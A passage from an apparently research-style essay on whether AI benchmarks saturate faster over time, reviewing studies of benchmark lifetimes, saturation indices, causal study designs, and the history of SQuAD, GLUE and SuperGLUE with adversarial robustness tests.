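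The researchers compared a world where all benchmarks are public with one where all are private. They measured the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of consumers whose needs resemble what it tests. When language models made the decisions, making the benchmarks private shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. On the clinical reasoning benchmark, for example, the private version gave less weight to knowledge and more to general reasoning, in which the companies were stronger, so scores rose even though the companies' products were no better for those consumers.

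This result depends heavily on weights the researchers chose. In the runs based on simple rules, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and hardly any came from companies redirecting their research. One setting also combines contamination, training on the test task and differences in how builders make private tests, so the simulation can't separate their effects. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a "hypothesis generator" and don't claim it predicts real markets.

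The simulation could be more useful for testing study designs. Nine of the 13 benchmarks enter it at set times, and it records each company's true abilities. A researcher could run it twice with the same random numbers, leaving out one release the second time. The difference between the runs would be the true effect of that release in the simulation, and the researcher could check whether difference-in-differences or synthetic control recovers it. A method that fails this check would be hard to trust with real scores, where nobody knows the true effect.

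### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are for log-odds and assume that none of the threats above applies. Where directed effort and fitting predict the same result, distinguishing them requires a fresh test of the same ability.

| Design | Directed effort | Difficulty selection | Fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series with backfilled models | Faster rise after a delay | No lasting change, but a one-off jump if the analysis includes the screening models | Jump or faster rise once models train for the test |
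| Difference-in-differences with a close twin | No difference, because both improve | No difference if builders selected both sets in the same way | Released test gains more |
| Difference-in-differences with a test of another ability | Released test gains more | No difference if selection and slopes match | Released test gains more |
| Staggered releases | Each benchmark speeds up after its own release | No change at release, unless builders time releases to coming progress | Each benchmark speeds up after its own release |
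| Synthetic control | Released test rises above the weighted average | No difference if the donors match the released test well | Released test rises above the weighted average |
| Random assignment of tasks | No difference, because both halves improve | No difference | Published tasks gain more |
| Random assignment of whole benchmarks | Published benchmarks gain more, including on fresh tests | No difference | Published benchmarks gain more, but not on fresh tests |

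## How fast benchmarks saturate, and whether the time is shrinking

People have claimed for years that benchmarks are saturating faster. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) wrote that models once took decades to match human scores on a benchmark and now took a few years. *Dynatask* (2022) said the time had fallen from several years to about one. By 2026, El Filali and Bedar put it at months, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warned that AI progress was outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it.

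If benchmarks are saturating faster, one possible reason is that developers now respond to each release more quickly. But it's hard to establish how long benchmarks take to saturate, let alone whether that time has changed.

### Thousands of score histories

Ott and colleagues collected the most data. They took results for 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository of scores, and traced record scores from 2008 to mid-2021. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, so the rest have no score history to study.

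The comparison of shapes covers only histories with at least five record scores spread over a year or more. There are 1,079 of these from 654 benchmarks, since one benchmark can have several metrics. A clustering algorithm sorted them into three groups. In 460 histories (43%), scores grew fairly steadily. In 378 (35%), scores came close to their highest value early and then barely moved. In the other 241 (22%), scores stagnated and then rose in a burst.

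The 35% covers only benchmarks with a long enough history of reported results, so it doesn't estimate the share of all benchmarks that saturate early. This filter excludes all the benchmarks that few people used and some of those that saturated fastest. For example, if researchers solved a benchmark in eight months and then stopped reporting results on it, its history would be too short to include.

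The histories also use different metrics, so Ott and colleagues converted each new record into a relative improvement:

r_i = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A)

Here R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} is the previous one, A is the first reported score and M is the highest. Each r is the share of the total improvement that came in one step. For clustering, they also rescaled every history to run from 0 to 1.

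Suppose the records on one benchmark are 20%, 30%, 38% and 40%, and on another 60%, 80%, 96% and 100%. Both have relative improvements of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so their normalised curves look identical. But the best system still fails most of the tasks on the first benchmark and none on the second. The method can't measure how far the records are from the highest possible score, because M is only the best score anyone has reported.

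Ott and colleagues wanted to set each floor with a trivial algorithm and each ceiling with expert answers, but most benchmarks lack this data. They say a curve can flatten because systems have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest, and their second group includes all three cases.

The shapes don't measure speed either. A benchmark that flattened out in one year can have the same shape as one that took eight. The researchers also stretched every history to the same length when they matched it to ideal versions of the three patterns.

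Missing results are another problem. Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of 365 papers that the repository covered about a third of the papers that set records. Only 14 papers in the sample had set one, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. These gaps can make steady growth look like stagnation followed by a burst, because the curve stays flat until the next record that the repository includes.

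They conclude that a significant fraction of benchmarks quickly trend towards saturation or stagnation, especially in recent years. Scores on many benchmarks in the data do level off. The comparison with earlier years is less certain, partly because a benchmark can look abandoned just because the data end. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how long benchmarks for today's language models last.

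### An index of how close the top models are

Akhtar and colleagues avoid the unknown ceiling by asking whether a benchmark can still separate the five best models. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of test items. They estimate the noise in the difference between the two scores, divide the difference by it, and convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

noise = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

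R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = exp(−R²)

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The noise is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the saturation index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

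The index doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the top five models scored between 10% and 11% on a 500-task benchmark, that benchmark would get an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's. LiveBench also gets 0.99, although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so every benchmark meets that condition. In their conference slides, they give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark that had stagnated rather than saturated.

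It doesn't measure speed either, because the formula contains no dates. A benchmark whose top models took ten years to bunch together gets the same value as one whose top models took ten weeks.

Using the square root of n is also unusual. Statisticians would normally divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues didn't want a few enormous benchmarks to dominate. Their version makes the noise much larger. With n instead of √n, MATH-500's index falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. Only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category after this change, though their ranking stays similar (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore more reliable than the headline figure of 29 out of 60. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also interprets the result cautiously, as evidence that top scores are close together rather than that the benchmarks have passed some fixed score.

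### Age, popularity and secrecy

Older benchmarks were saturated slightly more often, as expected if saturation takes time. The share with a high or very high saturation index was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant. With 20 benchmarks in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly half the time.

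Such a small gap could mean that new benchmarks saturate very quickly and catch up with the old ones. It could also reflect which old benchmarks were included, since Akhtar and colleagues looked for ones that developers still use. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025), a study of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that developers tend to stop using a benchmark once their scores on it are high. The old benchmarks still in use may therefore be the ones that took unusually long to saturate.

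Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression with many benchmark properties at once. Age and the number of test items predicted saturation most consistently, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of the size effect is built into the saturation index, because having more items reduces the estimated noise. With the same scores on 50,000 problems, MATH-500 would have an index of 0.42 instead of 0.92.

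Popularity is more relevant to the release effect, because widely used benchmarks should saturate more if developers' attention pushes scores up. After adjusting for the benchmarks' age, the researchers found no significant association between saturation and citations (a correlation of 0.22, p = 0.12), citation growth (0.13, p = 0.37) or appearances in developers' technical reports (0.05, p = 0.73).

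This is weak evidence against both directed effort and fitting. But with only 60 benchmarks, the true correlation with citations could be anywhere from about zero to 0.45. Most of the benchmarks had appeared in at least five developers' reports, so the study had few ignored benchmarks to compare with popular ones. Attention could also raise the scores of all the top models without bringing them closer together.

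The evidence on private test sets is much weaker. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise builders not to rely on secrecy. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, chance alone would produce a split that favourable to private tests about 6% of the time, so a simple count could not have shown a protective effect at the usual 5% level.

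A large study might still find that private tests saturate, because keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them but doesn't stop general progress. If most fast rises in scores happen because test makers choose questions just beyond current systems, a private test of similar difficulty should saturate about as soon as a public one.

Expert-written benchmarks seemed more durable. They were less saturated than other benchmarks of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, stayed unsaturated despite long use. The paper's abstract says expert curation makes benchmarks more resilient, but the main text says only that it may help, because the types of benchmark differ in age. Difficulty may also explain the pattern, since experts can write harder questions than crowdworkers can, and harder tests tend to last longer.

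### Five benchmark lifetimes

Tracking individual benchmarks is a more direct way to measure lifetimes. The table uses an 80% threshold, as do Deveci and Ataman. "At most" means that another model may have passed 80% earlier than the one listed.

| Benchmark | Release | Score near release | Later score | Months to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 86.4% (GPT-4, March 2023); above 90% for leading models by early 2025 | 30 |
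| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 87.7% (Grok 4, July 2025) | At most 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025), different agent software | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% (o1), no tools | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026), with tools | Not reached by this model after 22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5%, original 50 problems | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), corrected set of 43 | At most 14 |

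The GPQA Diamond scores come from Akhtar and colleagues. The benchmarks' makers and the models' developers published the scores for MMLU and SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported the later score on Humanity's Last Exam, which is reproduced in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Both FrontierMath scores appear in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

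Only the MMLU and GPQA Diamond comparisons use the same questions and tools throughout. Tools such as web search probably account for some of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-bench Verified, the software around the model changed, and OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, partly because some of its tests reject correct solutions.

The change to FrontierMath matters most because errors in the original Tier 4 problems would have kept even a perfect system below 80%, so the benchmark would have seemed never to saturate.

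Later scores are also getting harder to compare. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its main index now uses another version of the exam called HLE-Diamond. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, lists benchmarks from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, and none of the five in the table is among them. Once developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark, there may be no record of when models pass a higher threshold on it, such as 95%.

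In order of release, the times to 80% are 30 months, at most 20, 15, more than 22 for the model listed, and at most 14. The times appear to be shrinking, with Humanity's Last Exam as an exception. But five well-known benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, and such a list can mislead in several ways.

### Moving thresholds

Kiela and colleagues measured the time models took to reach human performance, and Deveci and Ataman used a score of 80% as the threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses 90%, and covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025. It also calls a benchmark saturated when the scores of models from the same period stop varying.

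The score chosen to count as saturation can affect measured benchmark lifetimes as much as the supposed trend does. Take a benchmark with a slope of 4 in Ho and colleagues' model, with capability growing at 0.55 units a year. If the best score starts at 10%, it reaches 70% after 17 months, 80% after 20 months and 90% after 24 months. Someone who timed old benchmarks to 90% and new ones to 70% would find that lifetimes had fallen by about 30%, even if scores on both followed the same path.

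People can cite GPQA as evidence of either very fast saturation or unusual durability. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart from the 2025 International AI Safety Report in which accuracy on its PhD-level science questions rises from 33% to the expert level of 70% within 15 months. But Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on an Epoch AI podcast that GPQA was only really saturated in the winter of 2025, two years after its release.

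Burnham prefers the second reading. GPQA's makers finished it before reasoning models existed, and paid experts to write questions and check one another's work. GPQA scores jumped when OpenAI released o1 but could still rise further, whereas o1 completely saturated some mathematics benchmarks that people had expected to be hard. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but now considers it clearly saturated.

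### Unfinished lifetimes

Deveci and Ataman compiled 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models, with sources up to August 2025. Models from at least one of the three developers had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 came out in 2025, eight in 2024 and two earlier. They concluded that models had already passed 80% on nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, which they took as a sign of rapid saturation.

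Their numbers don't quite support "nearly all". Ten of the 25 unfinished benchmarks came out before 2025. Even if all 27 finished ones did too, models had passed 80% on only 27 of the 37 benchmarks from before 2025, or 73%. Most unfinished benchmarks are new, but that would be true even if the typical lifetime had stayed the same for decades, because new benchmarks have had less time to saturate.

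Leaving out benchmarks that have not yet saturated can make lifetimes seem to shrink when they haven't. Suppose that half of each year's new benchmarks saturate after one year and the other half after four. By late 2026, all the benchmarks from 2020 would have saturated, after an average of 2.5 years. Only the short-lived half of those from 2024 would have saturated, after an average of one year, so the average lifetime would seem to have fallen by 60%.

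Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually estimate survival one period at a time, using only the patients they could observe in that period. For example, five of 20 benchmarks might saturate in their first year. Of the 15 that remain, five are only a year old, so they don't count toward the second-year estimate. Four of the other ten saturate in their second year. The estimated chance of lasting two years is then 15/20 × 6/10, or 45%. Averaging only the nine saturated benchmarks would suggest much shorter lives, because all nine lasted less than two years.

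Neither Ott and colleagues nor Deveci and Ataman estimated lifetimes this way. Doing so would require a list of benchmarks chosen at release, before anyone knew which would become popular or saturate. The list could include GDPx, a set of tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced it in November 2026 with a top score of 12%, so it was not saturated at launch, but its lifetime is not yet known.

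Other missing cases could hide a real decline in the time to saturation. Epoch AI and METR, which studies the abilities of AI agents, developed MirrorCode to test whether a model can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Tom Adamczewski, who led the engineering, said on Epoch AI's podcast that models had saturated many of the project's early tasks before the benchmark's release. If builders usually replace such tasks before publishing, studies of released benchmarks will miss the tasks that saturate fastest.

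### The choice of famous examples

*Dynatask* supports its claim with six benchmarks. MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet took several years to saturate, while SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE took about a year. All six are famous, and Kiela and colleagues' chart also uses popular benchmarks, which are a small minority. In Ott and colleagues' data, the top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%.

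Lists of well-known benchmarks probably exaggerate how much the time to saturation has shrunk, because they tend to leave out old benchmarks that were solved quickly but include recent ones. People still remember MNIST, from 1998, partly because researchers used it for so long. They would probably have forgotten a benchmark from the same year that was solved in six months, but they still remember one solved that quickly last year.

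The examples also don't fit the trend neatly. Switchboard dates from 1992, and speech recognisers were still far from mastering it in 2000, so "several years" understates how long it lasted. The newer benchmarks don't continue the trend either. If SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, released between 2016 and 2019, lasted about a year, then GPQA, at two years, and Humanity's Last Exam, at 22 months or more, have lasted longer. The thresholds differ, so this doesn't show that lifetimes have grown, but it's hard to find a steady fall from a year to a few months in these cases.

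Some older benchmarks also remain unsaturated. The two earliest in Deveci and Ataman's unsaturated group, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, both test understanding of video. ActivityNet dates from 2015, and ten years later none of the three developers had reported a score of 80% on it. This could reflect the developers' lack of interest as much as the benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that rapid saturation is mainly a problem for benchmarks with text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish in a few hours. Epoch's staff easily found a task outside this format that models couldn't do well. They laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The top models scored around 40%. If builders move towards tasks like this, the average benchmark could take longer to saturate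 even while AI progress speeds up.

There seems to be good evidence that the famous benchmarks of the late 2010s saturated faster than those of the 1990s. The evidence that saturation times have shrunk further since then is weaker, and comes mostly from a few prominent cases and from comparisons that change the saturation threshold or leave out benchmarks that haven't yet saturated.

### Why a shorter life doesn't show a release effect

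Even a real decline could have nothing to do with releases, since faster general progress or steeper slopes would also shorten lifetimes.

A growing release effect can also leave lifetimes unchanged. The benchmark with a slope of 4 took 20 months to go from 10% to 80%. Suppose that publication doubles the pace of progress on it, and that its builders make the tasks harder so that the best score starts at 0.3%. It will still take 20 months to reach 80%, even though half of the pace now comes from the release.

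It helps to compare how fast log-odds rise, because this allows for different starting scores. For MMLU and GPQA Diamond, which have four options per question, I first subtract the score from guessing:

adjusted score = (score − 25%) / 75%

On this basis, log-odds rose by about 1.0 a year on MMLU, 1.9 on GPQA Diamond, 1.7 on SWE-bench Verified, 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam and 5.7 on FrontierMath Tier 4, using the scores and dates in the table.

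So newer benchmarks do seem to climb faster, and their lower starting scores don't explain this. But general capability may also have started growing faster in April 2024. With a slope of 4, Ho and colleagues' growth rates would raise log-odds by 1.4 per year before that date and 2.8 per year after it. The first four benchmarks rose no faster than this, so general progress alone could explain their climbs. A release effect is still possible, because their true slopes may be lower than 4.

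The log-odds of the FrontierMath Tier 4 score rose by 5.7 a year, faster than the 3.8 or so expected from general progress. The expected figure assumes the newer growth rate in Epoch AI's capability index and a slope of 5 or 6, taken from the rough conversion to that index. The difference could be a release effect, but it could also come from faster general progress in 2026, an error in the estimated slope or the change of test set. Because the test has only 43 problems and the final score is so close to 100%, a single problem changes the final log-odds by about 0.7.

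The timing of saturation also points to general advances. Burnham describes three waves, in each of which many benchmarks were saturated at about the same time. Models around the level of GPT-4 mastered the easier question-answering tests, reasoning models then saturated some mathematics benchmarks, and coding agents have more recently saturated tasks that benchmark builders had thought were hard. If each benchmark's own release were the main cause, saturation dates should depend more on release dates and cluster less. However, developers may have made these advances partly by working towards earlier benchmarks.

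MirrorCode's early tasks are perhaps the clearest case of saturation without a release effect, since developers could not target unpublished tasks. However, they could target many other coding benchmarks, and the programs that models had to rebuild were already public. The case therefore shows that a test can saturate without being released, but not that models would have become as good at coding without published coding benchmarks.

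## SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE in the years of early pretraining

Between 2016 and 2021, AI systems overtook the human baselines on four well-known tests of English reading, while researchers were changing how they built such systems. Other researchers ran old models on altered and new questions, and their results give a fairly good picture of which gains were real. It is much harder to tell how many of those gains came from releasing the tests.

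### What the tests asked

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) in June 2016. They had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

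Each system gets two scores. Exact match is the percentage of its answers that are identical to an accepted answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Here p is the share of the system's words that appear in the accepted answer, and r is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system included. If the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", then p is 1 and r is 2/4, because the scoring ignores "the". The system's answer gets an F1 of 67% but no credit for exact match.

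On this version, known as SQuAD 1.1 after a small revision, a system could do well by picking the words that seemed most related to the question, since the paragraph always contained an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, which the paragraph doesn't give, so the system should decline to answer. One design scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where a system that always declined would get 48.9.

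*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, April 2018) covers a wider range of skills, with nine tasks assembled from existing datasets. In SST-2, a system decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In STS-B, it rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one MNLI pair, "I care" contradicts "I don't care". The GLUE score is the average over the nine tasks.

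SuperGLUE followed in May 2019. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six others. They rejected candidates that were too easy for BERT, a leading model of the time, which is a clear case of difficulty selection. In one task, a model is given the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut.

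| Test | Date | System | Score | Human baseline at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | June 2016 | Logistic regression | 51.0 | 86.8 |
| | October 2016 | Match-LSTM | 70.3 | 86.8 |
| | November 2016 | Best published model | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| | July 2017 | Best system | 84.7 | 91.2 |
| | From October 2018 | BERT | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | June 2018 | DocQA with ELMo | 66.3 | 89.5 |
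| GLUE | April 2018 | Baseline with ELMo | 70.0 | None |
| | June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | None |
| | October 2018 | BERT | 80.2 | None |
| | May 2019 | BigBird | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| | July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | BERT with extra training | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| | January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.3 | 89.8 |

Most of these scores come from the benchmarks' makers. *NewsQA* (2016) reports the SQuAD 1.1 score for November 2016, and Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) reports the one for July 2017. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), by Miller, Krauth and colleagues, reports BERT's score. Microsoft reported the SuperGLUE score for DeBERTa, which it developed.

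Systems had passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1 by June 2018. On SQuAD 2.0, a BERT-based system very narrowly passed the human F1 baseline in March 2019, and that May *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) described models of this kind as extremely close to human performance. *Dynatask* claims that SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE each took about a year to saturate. This is roughly right for GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, but systems took 20 months to reach even the human baseline on SuperGLUE.

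### How good were the humans?

These dates depend on human baselines that could easily have been different. Each SQuAD test question had at least three crowdworker answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human's attempt and scored it against the others, getting 86.8 F1. Most disagreements were about how many words to include. The later baseline was 91.2, and *NewsQA* reports 80.7 using a different method. Miller and his co-authors practised on 500 questions, then answered about 1,000 themselves and scored 95.1.

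Systems had passed the lowest of these human scores by July 2017, about a year after SQuAD 1.1's release. XLNet, from 2019, only equalled the highest. Systems therefore took either one year or three to reach human level, depending on which score is used.

Nangia and Bowman supplied GLUE's first overall human baseline, a score of 87.1, in May 2019, when the best system already scored 83.9. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Five people then answered each of 500 test items per task, or 145 for the smallest task, and the majority answer counted. XLNet passed the human score within two months.

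Much of its 1.3-point lead came from two tasks. One asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT had 364,000 training examples to learn how the dataset's makers labeled such pairs, while the crowdworkers had 20, and Nangia and Bowman could not write concise instructions that matched the labels. If people had matched BERT on this task, the human average would have been about 1.2 points higher.

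The other task, WNLI, tests whether a system knows what a pronoun refers to. In May 2019, no system on the GLUE leaderboard did better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1%. Several groups then used rules of thumb to create extra training examples, and the best score rose to 90.4%. That increase added 2.8 points to the average over GLUE's nine tasks. Without it, XLNet's average of 88.4 would have been 85.6, which is below the human baseline, so effort targeted at one task determined when systems passed people on GLUE.

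SuperGLUE's human baseline has a different weakness. It relies partly on majority votes over only 100 random test items per task, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). The human score was perfect on two of the eight tasks, but a perfect score on 100 items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. An error rate of 3% on both tasks would lower the overall baseline by 0.75 points, which is more than DeBERTa's 0.5-point lead over it. T5, an earlier Google model, had come within about a point of the baseline in late 2019, so ordinary sampling error could have moved the date of "superhuman" performance by a year.

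### From task-specific networks to pretraining

In 2016 and 2017, a typical team designed a neural network for SQuAD and trained it on SQuAD's training questions. BiDAF, a popular example, matched words in the question with words in the paragraph. Its general information about language came mostly from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. A word such as "board" had the same vector whether it meant a plank or a committee.

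ELMo, published in February 2018, gave each word a vector that depended on the sentence around it. Its developers trained networks to predict words in a large body of text, then used the networks' internal activity to compute these vectors. Researchers still needed a separate network for each task, but they could feed it better inputs. Adding ELMo to one SQuAD system raised its F1 from 81.0 to 85.8.

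OpenAI's GPT, in June 2018, mostly did away with the separate networks. OpenAI pretrained one large network to predict the next word in ordinary text, then fine-tuned the whole network on each task, adding only a small output layer. Google's BERT, in October, took a similar approach but learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. RoBERTa kept BERT's basic design and trained it for longer on more text. T5 treated every task as producing text from text, so the same model could translate a sentence or write out the answer to a question. DeBERTa changed how the network represents a word's meaning and position. The SuperGLUE paper attributes the gains on GLUE to larger models, more computing power and more data, as well as to better designs.

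An experiment by Nangia and Bowman shows how much pretraining contributed. They fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples from each GLUE task, and it scored 68.5. The best model at GLUE's launch scored 70.0 after training on the full datasets. On MNLI, BERT got 76.4% with 5,000 examples, about the same as the best launch model got with 393,000.

But task data still mattered. In Nangia and Bowman's comparison, BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE with the full training sets, 12 points higher than with 500 examples. As well as testing systems, these benchmarks supplied much of the data that systems learned the tasks from.

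### Whether the benchmarks led to pretraining

GLUE can't have prompted ELMo, the first of these models, which came out two months earlier and was used in GLUE's own baselines. Those baselines also included Skip-Thought, a general-purpose model from 2015. GPT followed GLUE by two months, which left little time to conceive, train and test a new kind of system in response. BERT came six months after GLUE, so GLUE could have influenced its developers' choices, but probably not the basic idea.

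GLUE more plausibly helped researchers recognise and adopt the best methods. An earlier collection of tests, SentEval, accepted only systems that turned each sentence separately into a vector. That restriction would have excluded much of BERT's advantage, because BERT can process two sentences together. GLUE accepted any system. It also included tasks with little training data, where a model that had already learned about language from other data should do best.

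The developers of GPT and BERT used GLUE to test and show off their models, according to Wang and colleagues' SuperGLUE paper. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes how GLUE became a general marker of progress in the field, although its makers had assembled it from a limited set of tasks. GLUE gave each model a single score, and BERT's was ten points above the launch baseline, which gave other groups a good reason to drop their own designs. Within nine months, several of them had models that beat BERT.

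These groups might have switched anyway. BERT also did very well on SQuAD, which had been public for two years. The transformer, the type of network behind GPT and BERT, came from work on machine translation. Pretraining would probably have spread through the field by 2019 without GLUE. It is much less clear that it would have spread without any shared tests, because researchers had used SQuAD, MNLI and the translation benchmarks for years to help them choose between methods.

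### Tasks that were public before GLUE

Researchers can look for a release effect directly with GLUE because three of its tasks, SST-2, MNLI and STS-B, were available before it. If combining them into one leaderboard sped up progress, scores should have risen faster after GLUE's release in April 2018 than before.

The earlier record is clearest for MNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained several types of model on it, including Decomposable Attention, published in 2016, which scored 72.4%, and ESIM, published in 2017, which scored 77.3%. For the other two tasks, the scores at GLUE's launch provide a starting point.

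| Task | Best GLUE launch score, April 2018 | BERT, October 2018 | BigBird, May 2019 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 90.4 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 76.9 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| STS-B (correlation × 100) | 79.3 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |

MNLI accuracy had been improving slowly, then rose by about ten points in six months. Some of this apparently large release effect is the difference between GLUE's plain baselines and the best systems of the day. GLUE did not tune its models for each task, and it reports that its single-task models generally fell short of the best known results. On MNLI, even ESIM did slightly better than GLUE's best model.

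The bigger problem is that pretraining arrived in the same year as GLUE, so an interrupted time series would count the effect of pretraining as part of GLUE's effect. A control benchmark would help. SQuAD 1.1 could serve as one because it came out two years before GLUE, so no new release should have affected progress on it in 2018.

BERT's gain over ELMo-based systems was about the same on SQuAD 1.1 as on SST-2 and MNLI, two tasks that GLUE had just promoted. Between GLUE's ELMo-based launch models and BERT, log-odds rose by 0.74 on SST-2 and 0.75 on MNLI, after adjusting for guessing. On SQuAD 1.1, F1 rose from 85.8 with an ELMo-based system to 92.7 with BERT, which is also a log-odds gain of 0.74.

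Such close agreement is partly luck, since scores on the two tests needn't rise at the same rate as models improve, and F1 isn't the same measure as accuracy. The comparison also can't rule out that GLUE influenced BERT's development. If it did, BERT's scores rose on SQuAD as well, so subtracting that rise hides the effect. GLUE even includes a task made from SQuAD questions. The figures do suggest that BERT's GLUE scores didn't come from specialising in GLUE at the expense of other reading tests.

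### Altered questions

By July 2017, the best system on SQuAD 1.1 was within seven F1 points of the human baseline. Jia and Liang doubted that such systems understood much of what they read, and tested them by adding a misleading sentence to each paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer, given in the paragraph, was John Elway. They added a sentence saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The addition didn't affect the correct answer, but a BiDAF system switched from Elway to Dean.

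To make these sentences, a program replaced names, numbers and other important words in the question with similar words or opposites. It then made up a false answer of the same type as the true one and combined the changed question and false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentences that contradicted the true answer. The main version of the test tried up to five sentences for each question and kept the one that produced the system's worst answer.

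Average F1 across 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but partly because the test counted the worst of several attempts, so even occasional carelessness lowered the score. In a fairer version that added one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2 and the 16 systems averaged 46.6.

Results on the altered questions also show that newer systems had become better at reading comprehension, but by less than the SQuAD leaderboard suggested. The best of the 16 systems beat SQuAD's original logistic regression baseline by 30.7 points on ordinary questions and by 19.4 points with one random sentence added. In log-odds, the second lead was a little more than half the first.

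BERT improved on these results too. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that a BERT-based model scored highest among the systems it compared on both versions of the test. The paper attributes this largely to the model's high score on ordinary SQuAD questions, and finds that the model was little more resistant to the added sentences than the others.

McCoy and colleagues ran a similar test for MNLI. They suspected that models used three shortcuts to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so they built HANS, a test in which each shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of the examples.

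| Shortcut: accept a conclusion if it is | True sentence | Conclusion the shortcut wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the sentence | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| An unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| A complete grammatical part of it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

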